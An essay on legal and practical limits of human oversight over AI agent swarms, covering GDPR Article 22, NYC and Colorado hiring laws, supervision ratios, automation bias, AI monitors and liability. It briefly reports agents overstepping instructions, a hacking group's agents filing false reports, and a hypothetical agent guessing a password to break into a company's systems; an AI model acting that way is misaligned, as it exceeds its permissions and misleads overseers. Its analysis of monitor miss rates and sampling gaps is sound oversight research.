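Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without any human intervention as an example. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, legislation authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to have a human step in and to contest the result.

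Article 22 doesn't apply if a human takes a real part in the decision. The cheapest way to try to avoid it would therefore be to pay someone to approve every decision without reviewing it.

The Article 29 Working Party, an official European advisory body on data protection, addressed what counts as real human oversight in *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the guidelines require oversight that is more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data. For example, an employee rubber-stamping automatically generated profiles doesn't count as human involvement, according to IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*.

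Privacy International (2017) welcomed the draft's warning against "fabricating human involvement" but wanted a sharper distinction between two of its examples. In one, a human decides whether to grant a loan after reading an automatically produced profile. In the other, an algorithm decides and the result goes straight to the applicant. A bank clerk who always follows the profile formally makes the decision, as in the first example, but the outcome is as automated as in the second.

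### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had turned down a woman, named as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked for the data behind her score, SCHUFA explained its method in broad terms but withheld the details as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

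The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". On those facts, the CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. A narrower reading would have left a gap in legal protection, because SCHUFA could have said that it decided nothing, and the bank generally couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

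If clients almost never interview anybody who isn't on the freelancer's shortlist, the agents' ranking probably counts as the decision, even though a human manager later chooses whom to hire. The freelancer would then need one of the three exceptions or a real human review before sending the list. This applies even if no applicant objects, because the court read Article 22 as a general prohibition.

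The ruling doesn't establish how good a human review has to be. As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scores were produced automatically, so the judges had no reviewer to assess. They also didn't say how often a bank must depart from the score. A client who interviews 40% of the applicants the agents ranked low is clearly using other information, while one who interviews 1% probably isn't. It is hard to say what rate between the two would be enough under the law.

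California's SB 53 has less to go on, since no guidance of this kind explains its phrase "meaningful human oversight".

### New York City let employers decide

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must pay for a yearly independent audit that checks whether the tool favours people of a particular sex, race or ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

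The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. The city's rules limit this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer that gives an AI score 40% of the weight and an interview 60%, though it would cover one that used the same software with the weights reversed.

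In *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, 155 students posed as job seekers and checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

The researchers couldn't show that any one employer had broken the law, although the result looks like mass disobedience. An employer without a published audit might have carried one out and kept the results private, might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that its managers had enough influence to take the tool out of scope. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". An outsider can count the employers that clearly comply but can't tell how many of the rest are breaking the law.

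Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for one violation, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. A common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases is that the less successful group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. Employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish them.

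Enforcement did little to settle the matter. The New York State Comptroller examined the first two years of enforcement and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

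The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though its reviews had been poor at finding violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints. That may change, as WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department under a new commissioner, with more money and staff and an interest in AI-related practices.

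Local Law 144 illustrates a risk for any rule that depends on how much a human was involved. Outsiders can't readily tell how an employer's managers use a score, because they see only a job advert and a rejection email. They would have the same difficulty checking a swarm operator's claim to have supervised 500 agents.

### Colorado's definition of human review

Colorado has tried to avoid this problem. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on May 14, 2026. It replaces the state's AI Act, which was the first American law to place broad duties on both developers and deployers of high-risk AI (Holland & Knight, 2026).

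Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the duties apply when software "materially influences" an important decision in areas such as hiring, lending, housing or health care. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Software isn't exempt just because a human makes the final decision. The duties generally don't apply to software that only summarises applications for a human reader, without scoring or ranking them.

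| Rule | When it covers a hiring tool | If a manager makes the final choice |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | The decision rests solely on automated processing | It may still apply if the manager nearly always follows the ranking |
| Local Law 144 | The output is the only factor, is the heaviest factor, or overrules other conclusions | The employer works out whether the tool is still covered |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | It still applies |

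Under Colorado's law, from January 1, 2027, a company that uses such software to help reject someone must explain the software's role within 30 days. The rejected person can then ask for "meaningful human review", which this law defines in more detail than the others do. The reviewer must have training and the authority to approve, change or override the decision, and must consider the available relevant primary evidence. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the software's purpose, its limits and the main factors behind its output, and must not "default to the system output".

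This is a good definition of real oversight. But a company has to provide the review only when someone asks for it, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Someone who uses a swarm to reject 20,000 people could argue that properly reviewing even 2,000 of those decisions would cost too much. The attorney general has to write rules on these rights by the start of 2027 and could narrow that exception.

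### How many agents can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers worked on this question long before language models could run as agents. Jacob Crandall, Michael Goodrich and colleagues at Brigham Young University used a simple formula in a 2005 paper on controlling teams of robots. They called the number of robots one person can handle the "fan-out":

**Fan-out = (time a robot can work unattended ÷ time it needs from the person) + 1**

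The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. If an agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of review, the fan-out is 20 ÷ 2 + 1 = 11. After reviewing one agent, a person has 20 minutes to review the other ten before the first is ready again.

With 1,000 agents, the person has the same 22 minutes to review all of them, or about 1.3 seconds each. Giving every agent its full two minutes would take more than 33 hours of continuous work.

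Eleven is an upper limit because the formula assumes that the agents finish one at a time and that the person switches between them instantly. If the person needs an extra minute to remember what each agent was doing, the limit falls to seven. The limit rises if the agents can work unattended for longer, but more can go wrong in three hours than in 20 minutes, so a high fan-out doesn't necessarily mean good supervision.

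Anthropic's timings for GTG-1002, the state-backed hacking group, put its fan-out at roughly 7 agents per operator (with ten-minute reviews and one-hour attacks) to 121 (with two-minute reviews and four-hour attacks). The group had about 30 targets, so a few operators could plausibly have given each break-in proper attention. At 11 agents per supervisor, OpenAI's 10,000 mathematical agents would have needed about 900 supervisors.

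### 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, spent about a second reviewing each claim flagged by a system called PxDx. The system compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna would cover for it. When the two didn't match, the system marked the claim for denial and passed it to a company doctor to sign.

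Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or roughly 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took about ten seconds to sign off on 50 denials at a time.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx helped it pay doctors faster for routine procedures, and that the review took place after treatment, so nobody lost access to care. A patient could still have to pay the bill.

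A better defence of this kind of system is that the real oversight happens earlier. If doctors carefully decide which tests suit which diagnoses, a computer can apply the list without a doctor rereading it for every claim. This is reasonable for a fixed list, provided somebody checks how it works in practice, but much less convincing for agents, which can respond to an instruction in ways its author never considered. Even with a fixed list, the doctor's signature adds no oversight if the doctor hasn't read the file.

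### How often do people let agents act without asking?

Most operators don't review every action. In February 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study based on records of how people use its models. New users of Claude Code let the agent carry out every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

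Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between one human message and the next.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. That seems plausible, and it may be better supervision than clicking "yes" to everything.

However, people often click "yes" to everything. When Anthropic introduced an automatic approval system in March 2026, it reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests were surely harmless, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic worried that people were getting tired of the prompts and no longer reading them.

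Anthropic estimated that, across the wider range of agents customers build on its models, 73% of actions came from agents with some kind of human involvement, and only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. These estimates are rough because another AI model made the judgements and Anthropic often can't see what happens outside its own service. Little of this evidence concerns swarms, and someone who carefully watches one coding agent may be unable to watch 300.

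### Do reviewers notice when the machine is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Experiments suggest this bias is strong. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, systems should help overseers stay aware of it.

In a 2023 study in *Radiology* by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

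These trained people looked at the primary evidence and had far more than 1.3 seconds for each case. Experience helped, but even the experts were wrong more often than right when the machine gave them a wrong answer.

People also miss problems when a machine fails to raise an alarm. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students in a simple flight simulation who had no automated aid noticed 97% of the events they were supposed to catch. Students with a usually reliable aid noticed only 59% of the events that it missed, although their other instruments showed those events.

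Neither experiment involved AI agents, and professional reviewers might do better with practice. But the radiologists and students could check the machine against other evidence, whereas a swarm operator who sees only an agent's summary has nothing to compare it with.

### Sampling, alerts and AI monitors

Managers of large organisations oversee their staff without reading every email. They check some of the work, ask staff to report problems and rely on other people to supervise. An operator could do the same with a swarm, so being unable to read everything 1,000 agents produce doesn't make oversight impossible.

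Checking a random sample of results works well for common errors but not for rare ones. If 1,000 agents each produce a result every 20 minutes, they produce 24,000 in an eight-hour day. A person who spends two minutes on each review can check 240 of them, or 1%. If 1% of the results are faulty, a random sample of 240 has about a 91% chance of including at least one faulty result. The operator can then stop the swarm and look for the cause. If just one of the 24,000 results is disastrous, the sample has only a 1% chance of including it.

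The operator could instead approve only the actions that can't be undone. If each agent takes 50 actions in 20 minutes, it takes 1,200 a day, and at Anthropic's rate of 0.8% about ten of them would be irreversible. A person who can do 240 reviews a day could then supervise 25 agents, about twice as many as before, though somebody still has to recognise which actions are irreversible.

AI monitors could let one person oversee even more agents. Anthropic's automatic approval system uses a model to check an agent's actions before they happen. In the company's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. A 0.4% rate would mean about five false alarms per agent per day, so a person who had to review every one could handle about 50 agents. The monitor can avoid most of those interruptions by telling the agent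 to try something else. One person could then run 1,000 agents, but the monitor would do most of the supervising.

An alert also has to arrive in time. OpenAI's alert about the Hugging Face break-in came eight days after agents got onto the servers.

Whether the law should accept these methods depends on what the law protects. Article 22 applies to the decision about each person, so reviewing 1% of job applicants leaves the decisions about the other 99% fully automated. SB 53 concerns whether a human supervised criminal conduct that causes a very large loss, and a court might accept sampling there, particularly if the operator sometimes stopped the agents. Colorado's law relies partly on the rejected person to report a problem, which can work when a company has to tell people about the decision. That wouldn't help victims of a data theft who don't know it has happened.

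*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) argues that in some systems no amount of oversight is enough. Using a mathematical model, Tibebu and Shemtaga prove that once agents are sufficiently autonomous and humans and agents influence one another in a loop, no way of assigning responsibility to individuals can meet four conditions at once. Each person or agent held responsible must have contributed to the outcome, nobody may bear more responsibility than they could foresee, at least one must bear a real share, and the shares must add up to the whole. The 3,000 groups they simulated behaved as the theorem predicts.

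The second and fourth conditions are the ones that matter for a swarm. If operators answer only for what they could foresee, and the agents do many unforeseeable things, no one answers for some of what the agents do. But a legislature can drop the second condition and hold people responsible for things they couldn't predict, as the law already does with employers in some situations. The theorem is a good reason to doubt that better monitoring alone will solve the problem, but it doesn't prevent a court from holding one operator responsible for everything.

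### What could a court examine?

A judge who has to decide whether supervision was meaningful doesn't need a theory of autonomy. The European guidelines, Colorado's definition and the Cigna case suggest four things to look at:

| Evidence | Sign of real oversight | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Long enough to read what the decision depends on | A simple check may take only seconds, and an open window doesn't prove that anybody was reading |
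| Information | Access to the original files or logs | An agent's summary can look complete and be wrong |
| Authority | The reviewer can reject a result or stop the agents without asking anyone | A quota can make rejection impractical even if the rules allow it |
| Rate of overrides | The reviewer rejects roughly as many results as are actually faulty | A low rate may mean good agents or an inattentive reviewer |

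The criminal who clicked "approve" after every 1,000 thefts, in the earlier example about SB 53, would do badly on the first test, because thirty seconds per click is only 0.03 seconds per theft. GTG-1002's operators would do well on time and authority but less well on information, because some of their agents' reports were false.

Override counts are the hardest evidence of oversight to interpret, because nobody knows how many rejections to expect without a separate investigation. If a reviewer approves all 24,000 results in a day and a later investigation finds that 240 were faulty, the review was probably worthless. A company can test its reviewers by mixing in results it knows to be wrong, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff check. A reviewer who misses most of the planted errors provides little oversight, however long each review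 takes.

Judging whether a human's oversight was real depends on records. Colorado will require companies to keep evidence of their compliance for at least three years, but a criminal has no reason to keep any. The AI provider may have logs of what the operator typed and when, which would at least show the time between an agent's report and the approval. If the swarm runs on a downloaded model, the only logs may be on the operator's computer.

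## What happens to rules that count people?

Many rules limit activity by counting people instead of actions. A research funder can let scientists apply as often as they like, because a good application takes weeks to write. An online shop can let customers browse without limit, because each customer has limited free time. The number of people also matters in conspiracy law, because a conspiracy generally requires at least two.

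A person with 1,000 agents can do far more than these rules were designed for and still count as one person. The operator is a real person with a real name, so each submission looks normal by itself. Good supervision doesn't help much, because a well-supervised swarm can still send 1,000 applications.

### 22 million comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), asked for public comment on repealing its "net neutrality" rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

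Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) describes where the fake comments came from. A 19-year-old college student used software to file 7.7 million comments supporting the rules, all under fake names. A coalition of internet providers and trade groups that opposed the rules paid $4.2 million for 8.5 million fake comments, or about 49 cents each. Its contractors were supposed to recruit real supporters with prizes such as gift cards, but they made up the responses and attached the names of real consumers who hadn't agreed. The attorney general's office couldn't trace another 1.6 million.

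Three contractors paid $4.4 million in surrendered profits and penalties, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud.

Checking that each commenter existed would have stopped the student but not the contractors, who used real people's names. To catch the contractors, somebody had to ask those people whether they had commented.

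A swarm could pass both checks. Suppose a lobbying firm finds 50,000 people who support its position and agree to sign a letter, and its agents write a different letter for each. Every signer exists and consented. People have signed form letters for decades, and it's hard to object to somebody getting help with their writing. But an agency can recognise 50,000 copies of a form letter and answer them together, which is harder to do with 50,000 different letters. The different letters also make it look as if each signer cared enough to write one.

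In principle the number of comments shouldn't matter, because federal agencies don't treat comments as votes. The FCC repealed the rules anyway. But agencies have to respond to significant points that commenters raise. If agents produce 3,000 plausible technical objections to a rule, staff have to read them all to find out which ones deserve an answer.

### Six grant applications a year

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, had a similar problem with grant applications. NIH (2025) cites evidence that AI tools had let some principal investigators (the scientists who lead projects) submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Since September 25, 2025, NIH has accepted only six applications a year from each principal investigator, not counting those for training and conference grants.

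NIH also refuses applications that AI has substantially written. If it discovers the AI's role after awarding a grant, it can withhold money or end the grant. Enforcing this rule requires detecting AI text, which is harder than checking whether someone has exceeded the six-application limit.

NIH's cap of six applications a year affects few people. According to the agency's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024. NIH bars reviewers from using AI for their critiques, so AI could speed up the writing of applications but not their review. NIH doesn't say how many scientists sent 40 applications, but a few would be enough to waste a lot of reviewers' time.

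A scientist could try to avoid the cap by putting colleagues' names on the extra applications. Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026) explains that an application counts only towards the limits of the principal investigators it lists. Forty applications would therefore need seven willing scientists. Each would use up part of their allowance and risk their reputation, so this is much harder than inventing names for a comment form.

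Registering another company is easier than recruiting another scientist. A recent law on research grants for small businesses requires a yearly limit on how many proposals each company, "including its affiliates", can submit, according to UIC's *NIH Updates* (2026). A founder therefore can't get around the limit just by registering ten companies.

### Exemptions for small employers

Laws often exempt businesses with few employees. The main US law against employment discrimination, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, applies to employers with at least 15 employees. An AI agent isn't an employee, so a one-person business with 1,000 agents still has a headcount of one.

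That exemption may not matter much here, because a business that hires almost nobody has few chances to discriminate as an employer. Title VII also covers a larger employer's "agents", in the legal sense of people and firms that act for it, so the freelancer who screens job applications might be covered through clients with 15 or more employees.

Headcount is a much worse guide when a law protects people outside the business. The Colorado AI Act, which the state replaced in May, would have excused many deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from assessing their systems' impact and from running a risk management programme. A lender with three employees and 1,000 agents could have judged 100,000 borrowers and still qualified for the exemption, provided it met the other conditions, such as not training the system on its own data.

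Legislators can fairly easily fix a rule that counts employees by having it count the people affected instead. California's consumer privacy law already does this in one of its tests, which covers businesses that buy, sell or share the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households. Under a similar test, a lender with three employees and 100,000 borrowers would be judged mainly by its number of borrowers.

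### When is a post "the result of a person"?

California's bot disclosure law, which has applied since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Operators can comply by clearly disclosing the bot. The law defines a bot as an automated account where all or substantially all of the actions or posts "are not the result of a person".

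An operator could run 2,000 invented personas that each post about an election three times a day. Agents would write everything, and the operator would click "publish" on each post. At two seconds a click, publishing the day's 6,000 posts would take three hours and 20 minutes.

The operator's lawyer could argue that every post is the result of a person because a person approved it. The lawyer could go further and argue that everything the agents do results from the operator's decision to start them. A court would probably reject this broader argument, because somebody starts every bot and the law would then cover nothing.

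The argument about approval is harder to dismiss, since the clicks are real human actions and no post appears without one. Still, the law is meant to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine, and two seconds of approval doesn't make the machine's words the operator's own. A court that gives weight to this purpose should ask who decided what the post says. The operator could also use the phrase "substantially all" to avoid the law by writing a fifth of the posts by hand.

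Something close to this happened in an experiment that became public in April 2025. Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit debating forum. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The researchers said they had manually reviewed every comment before it appeared, but this didn't make the accounts any less deceptive to the people replying to them. The California law wouldn't have applied even without the review, because the researchers weren't selling anything or trying to influence an election.

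Other research suggests that operators may need to do even less. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando, Ye, La Gatta and colleagues simulated influence campaigns on a social network. Telling the agents which other accounts shared their goal produced almost as much coordination as letting them discuss and vote on a strategy. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder, Cha, Baronchelli and colleagues warn of networks of personas that keep their identities over time, vary their wording and adapt to replies, and include "minimal human oversight" in their definition of such a swarm.

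The bot law most clearly covers those hands-off swarms. It would also have covered the Chinese dating-app studio's 4,700 characters if they had been talking to Californians, since nobody could have approved two messages a second and the studio was charging people to chat. An operator with a smaller network who is patient enough to review its messages has a better defence. SB 53's autonomy condition has the same odd effect of favouring people who check the machine's work.

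### Does an agent inherit its user's rights?

Online platforms also count people, usually as customers with accounts. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, are in court over whether a customer can send an agent in their place.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop from the user's Amazon account. Amazon sued in November 2025. It accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a user and for refusing to stop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). In March a judge temporarily barred the assistant from making purchases on Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order on August 4.

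The main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits access without authorisation, so the case depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the judges considered the assistant "a tool, not a person", and concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability.

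That supports the view that existing law can find the human behind a swarm. If the assistant is a tool, 1,000 assistants are presumably 1,000 tools, and the operator is responsible for the access. But the judges relied on how Comet works. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes their finding that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and needs direction from the user. An agent that chooses which sites to enter fits that description less well.

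The court ruled only on access under the anti-hacking laws and left other claims open. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman adds that a software company could still become the legally responsible party if it does enough to help its users, though nobody knows how much is enough.

The ruling also doesn't give agents their users' rights. It treats the customer as the one accessing Amazon's site, but Amazon can still set conditions for access, and the court noted that it may do so through its terms of service. On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest request on September 10.

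On September 21 Amazon then filed a new version of its complaint, this time relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). It had also just started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a message telling Muse's users that unauthorised agents violate the conditions those users had agreed to as customers. A shopper who sends an agent may therefore be breaking a contract even if nobody is breaking the anti-hacking law.

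### Should platforms have to let agents in?

Perplexity argues that people have always been free to send an assistant. It says Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor" (Customer Experience Dive) and would rather show people adverts and sponsored results (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). An agent that compares prices and ignores adverts could save its user money, and could especially help someone who finds websites hard to use. The Ninth Circuit had some sympathy for this argument, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

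Amazon replies that apps that buy things for customers should operate openly, as food delivery apps do with restaurants, and respect a business's decision not to take part. Amazon also told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use those details without seeing them.

Amazon's request for agents to identify themselves seems reasonable, because Amazon can't set sensible limits on traffic it can't recognise. Its complaint that agents bypass personalised shopping pages is weaker, since some customers wouldn't miss those pages. Both companies want to influence what people buy, so neither is a neutral judge of what shoppers need.

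Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on July 21. It would let people delegate to agents "on the same terms as a user". Platforms would have to provide a separate entrance for registered agents, and the agents would have to protect users' data and act in their interests (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Warner's office (2026) says this would let start-ups compete on equal terms with the biggest technology companies.

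The bill doesn't address agents like Comet that control a user's browser, or specify who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. It was before the Senate Commerce Committee when the law firm wrote its analysis.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the June discussion draft from Senator Warner's office, would let a user appoint "1 or more" agents and sets no maximum. It would also give agents no greater access than their user has, so if a shop limits each customer to two games consoles, a customer with 500 agents could still buy only two.

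Most shops don't limit how often a customer may check a price, because no human would check 40,000 prices an hour. 500 agents given the same terms as a user could do that all day. The draft lets platforms set reasonable limits on the volume of requests and charge fees for requests above them. Both the limits and the fees must be in proportion to the costs and risks the agents create.

Someone who runs their own agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, before using the new entrance. Platforms could also shut out agents that repeatedly help with fraud. The agents would have to keep records of what they do, but the user could tell them to delete those records, so the requirement wouldn't help much against a dishonest operator. According to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, some things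 the plan depends on, such as agents whose behaviour consumers can understand, don't exist yet.

### Quotas, fees and proof of personhood

A rule that can no longer rely on human effort as a limit needs something else. It could set a quota for each person, charge for each action, or ask for proof that a distinct human is behind each account. Here is roughly what each would have done to the net neutrality comments:

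| Remedy | The student | The broadband contractors | An honest commenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comment per name | Little effect, because software can invent names | Little effect, because they had plenty of real names | Almost no burden |
| A fee of one cent per comment | $77,000 in fees | $85,000 on top of the $4.2 million | One cent, and the trouble of paying it |
| One comment per verified person | Stopped after one comment | Stopped, unless they could borrow or buy people's credentials | Has to obtain a credential |

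Quotas work for NIH because principal investigators are scarce and their universities can identify them. A quota mostly limits honest people when others can easily invent extra names.

A small fee would probably have deterred the student but not an industry that was already paying 49 cents a comment. A $1 fee would have tripled the industry's costs, but it would also have charged ordinary people for speaking to their government. Fees suit shops better, because heavy users cost them money. Even there, a fee won't deter somebody using stolen payment details, and a free allowance for each user encourages operators to pose as several users.

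That makes proof of personhood attractive. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Each issuer would give a person only one credential. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises to do something similar.

Older tests for telling people from machines are becoming less useful. In a 2025 study in *PNAS*, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent to answer online surveys. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents.

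However, a credential shows only that a human exists, and a swarm already has a human behind it. The credential would need a quota to limit what that person's agents can do. People could also rent out their credentials. At $10 each, an operator could rent 10,000 of them for $100,000. The 50,000 willing signers in the lobbying example would pass the check without cheating. People who refuse an iris scan or can't reach an issuer might lose the chance to comment. Standards for identifying agents could help platforms recognise honest ones, but they wouldn't show whether 1,000 accounts belong to one person.

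For public comments, an agency could start with a much cheaper check, which is to write to a random sample of the people named. About four in five of the comments in 2017 were fake. If the FCC had contacted 100 commenters, it could have expected around 39 to be real people whose names the contractors had used without permission. Even if only ten of them had replied to say they hadn't commented, the agency would have known that something was wrong.

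## Who pays when a swarm causes harm?

A person who loses money because of an agent swarm can try to recover it from the operator, the model's developer, or both. The operator is usually easier to blame but less able to pay. Existing law lets a careful operator run a swarm that does more harm than good, because a victim normally has to prove carelessness.

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new AI rules, but there is little precedent on who owes what when an agent causes damage.

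Someone who deliberately uses a swarm to steal or deceive clearly owes compensation. Under two general California rules listed in the state Assembly's *AB 316* analysis, anyone who takes a thing without consent must normally return it, and anyone who deceives another person into acting against their own interests must pay for the damage. The difficulty in those cases is finding the operator and the money.

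The law is less clear when the operator had a lawful purpose. Take the freelancer whose agent guesses a password and breaks into a company's system while looking for sales leads. Suppose the agent then accidentally damages the company's customer database, and the repairs cost $10,000.

### Three routes to compensation

The company could sue the freelancer for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. In California, people are generally responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or themselves (California Senate Rules Committee, *AB 316*, 2025). A freelancer who gave the agents unrestricted internet access and never looked at their logs would probably lose. One who blocked login pages, tested the agents and checked a sample of their work would have a good defence, even if an agent found a way around the block.

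American courts also often reject negligence claims from strangers who lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. A wrecked database may count as property damage, but a sale lost because an agent spread a false rumour probably doesn't.

A second route is to treat the agent like an employee. Under vicarious liability, employers generally have to pay for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If this applied here, the freelancer's careful testing would be no defence. The company would only have to show that the agent did something that would be wrongful if a human employee did it. The freelancer would struggle to argue that the agent was acting outside its work, since it guessed the password to get a better list.

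The obstacle is that software isn't an employee. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the standard American definition of agency, which requires both sides to agree to the relationship. The law doesn't recognise an AI system as a party that can agree to anything. The appeals court's view of Perplexity's shopping assistant as a tool also weakens this second route, because nobody is vicariously liable for a tool. But the ruling concerned only the anti-hacking laws, so another court could still accept the comparison with employees.

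The third route is a claim against the developer. Companies that sell defective products can be liable to the people those products injure, but it isn't settled whether an AI model is a product. In Garcia v. Character.AI, a case about a teenager's suicide, a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, says developers still argue that product liability laws don't apply to them.

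Even if the model is a product, the company has to show that it was defective. American law usually separates manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its design, from design defects, which affect every item. A manufacturer pays for manufacturing defects without any proof of carelessness. For design defects, victims in many states must show that a safer design was practical, which is difficult without access to the developer's records. Herbosch (2025) proposes in *Liability for AI Agents* that inadequate training data be classified as a manufacturing defect, which would make such claims easier. The developer could still reply that the freelancer chose the agents' tools and permissions, which is often a good defense when the swarm is self-built.

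Courts have been less willing to excuse companies that blame their own chatbots. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, calling them "above all an expression of Google's business activities" (Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*). Both cases concern statements to the public, so a court could easily apply the same reasoning to false messages that a swarm sends for its operator, but less easily to a break-in that the operator never wanted.

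### What California's AB 316 changes

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars Air Canada's argument. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The state senate's analysts found no case in which that defence had succeeded, so the law is mostly a precaution.

Its wording suits swarms well because it has no training compute threshold, revenue test or autonomy condition. It covers the freelancer, the model's developer and anyone who modifies an open-weight model at home. An operator who wasn't supervising the agents can't excuse the harm by saying they acted on their own.

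But AB 316 doesn't make anybody pay automatically. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". In a negligence case, the company with the damaged database still has to prove that:

- the freelancer failed to take reasonable care;
- that failure caused the damage;
- harm of this general kind was foreseeable;
- the repairs really cost $10,000.

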